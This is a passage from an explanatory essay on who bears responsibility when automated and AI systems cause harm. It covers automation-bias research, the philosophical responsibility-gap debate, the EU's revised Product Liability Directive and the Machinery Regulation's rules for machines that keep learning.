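- Fourteen emphasise that officials have discretion to overrule the software.
- Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, though none of them defines it precisely.

The evidence against relying on discretion includes decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. People fail to act because no alert appeared (errors of omission) and follow bad advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission). London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. People also overrule software at the wrong times. American judges have often rejected a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they tend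 to be harsher towards black defendants than white ones with the same risk score.

However, one evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of child neglect, found that staff had overridden many of the software's errors. Green mentions this but thinks the great majority of research supports the opposite conclusion.

Later studies largely support him. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. In a small 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained in using AI diagnosed invented cases with help from a chatbot. They scored about 85% on average when its advice was sound and 73% when the researchers had put errors into its advice on half of the cases.

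People who oversee an AI can also lose the skills they need to oversee it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before the clinics adopted it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

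This research is mostly about oversight in which a person reviews each recommendation. Little of it covers off switches, spending limits or staged releases, which would have been more useful at Knight and CrowdStrike. The meta-analysis also found that combining people and AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI. A benefits officer who can phone an employer can do better than the software, but one who sees only the same yearly total would add delay without much protection.

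Green would let governments use algorithms under what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any planned human review works. It could use the system only after public review and approval. This process might well have stopped Robodebt, whose cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. It would also delay useful systems, and the public could still approve a bad one. But checking a rule once before anyone uses it seems much more realistic than expecting staff to catch its errors 20,000 times a week.

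Green also argues that requiring human review can protect the wrong people. An agency can buy faulty software, assign a junior official to approve its decisions and then blame that official for the mistakes.

### The responsibility gap

Even when everyone agrees that people were involved, it can be hard to say who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*, that sometimes nobody does. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

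1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
3. So for some of what it does, it is not fair to hold either of them responsible.
4. The machine can't take the blame instead.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thought that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and that using such weapons would therefore be wrong.

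The responsibility gap comes from learning, so it does not arise for machines that only follow written rules. A programmer can read "divide by 26" and work out how it will affect a seasonal worker. By Matthias's argument, responsibility is therefore easiest to assign in the cases that best fit the claim about robots following their programming. The petrol stations' pricing software is a more plausible example of a gap, because the owners may not have known that it had learned to avoid competition.

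Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons, demanding an explanation and imposing a sanction. We can direct some of these at the people involved and some, in a limited way, at the machine, for example by correcting it or taking it out of use. We therefore have ways to respond, but correcting a machine may not satisfy a bereaved family who want someone to admit fault.

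Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022). He says that people who believe in these gaps have not made clear when they occur or why we should worry about them, though he does not try to prove that they never occur. He sees no strong reason to reject a machine that reduces deaths overall just because nobody is to blame for the deaths that remain.

I think the second premise of Matthias's argument proves less than it seems to. A petrol station owner may be unable to predict a particular price, but can know that the software is unpredictable and decide to use it without a price limit. Dog owners can't predict every bite either, but we still expect them to use a lead. The responsibility gap is then limited to harm that nobody could have anticipated even in general terms, and someone can still be required to pay for that harm.

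### Compensation without fault

Criminal law often requires a guilty mind. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes intent as a hurdle to establishing criminal responsibility in Malta for an act that an AI system caused. Product liability requires neither intent nor carelessness.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

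Suppose a heating controller loses contact with its sensors, assumes that every flat is at 25°C and shuts off the boiler. An elderly tenant develops hypothermia. To claim compensation from the manufacturer, she does not have to show that a programmer was careless. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the controller was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

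If the controller was defective and a caretaker also failed to notice the cold, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, because a third party's mistake does not reduce its liability to her. The law therefore accepts that a machine's defect and a person's mistake can both cause the same harm. But if the controller worked properly and the caretaker typed 12 instead of 21, the victim would have a harder case, because she would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a controller for 300 flats to warn about such a setting.

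Several provisions deal with software that changes after sale. A court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control. However, one defence leaves something like a responsibility gap, because the manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that member states may limit or drop this defence.

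The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for purely financial losses. Most of the damage in the table is therefore outside the directive, including Knight's trading losses, the higher rents and the lost jobs. Only individuals can claim, so an airline could not use the directive to recover its costs after an outage.

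The new rules apply to products first sold or put into use from 9 December 2026, and earlier products remain under the old rules. Some accounts give a slightly different date because the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the start forward by a day. Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will probably be late. Eversheds Sutherland, a law firm, reported in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 countries had started and 13 had made no significant progress. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has passed its own law, so for now an injured person's rights may depend on where they live.

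The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Act mainly requires companies to reduce risks in advance, so it does not determine who compensates a victim.

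### Safety rules for machinery

Manufacturers also have to meet safety requirements before they sell a machine. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and will apply in every member state from 20 January 2027 without further national laws.

The regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and design it so that power cuts, lost network connections and errors in its control logic don't create hazards. This matters for factory robots that share a controller, but a robot that stops safely when its connection fails may still halt production.

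Machines whose behaviour can evolve after sale must meet extra requirements. They must stay within their defined task and space, people must be able to correct them at all times, and manufacturers must make it possible to record data about safety decisions. The law also treats learned behaviour as riskier than fixed rules by requiring an outside body to assess any machine learning that performs a safety function, whereas manufacturers can assess many conventional machines themselves.

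In July 2026, the EU dropped its plan to apply the AI Act directly to machines with high-risk AI, alongside the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without equivalent AI rules in the meantime. The criticism is fair for data quality and bias, but the regulation's own requirements for control systems will still apply from January. The gap may also affect few machines at first. According to UK government analysis in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) for Northern Ireland, relatively few are expected to count as high-risk.

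The Machinery Regulation generally doesn't cover robotaxis because separate EU rules govern the approval of motor vehicles. It does cover factory robots, but its requirements concern health and safety, so a welding robot can meet all of them and still put people out of work.
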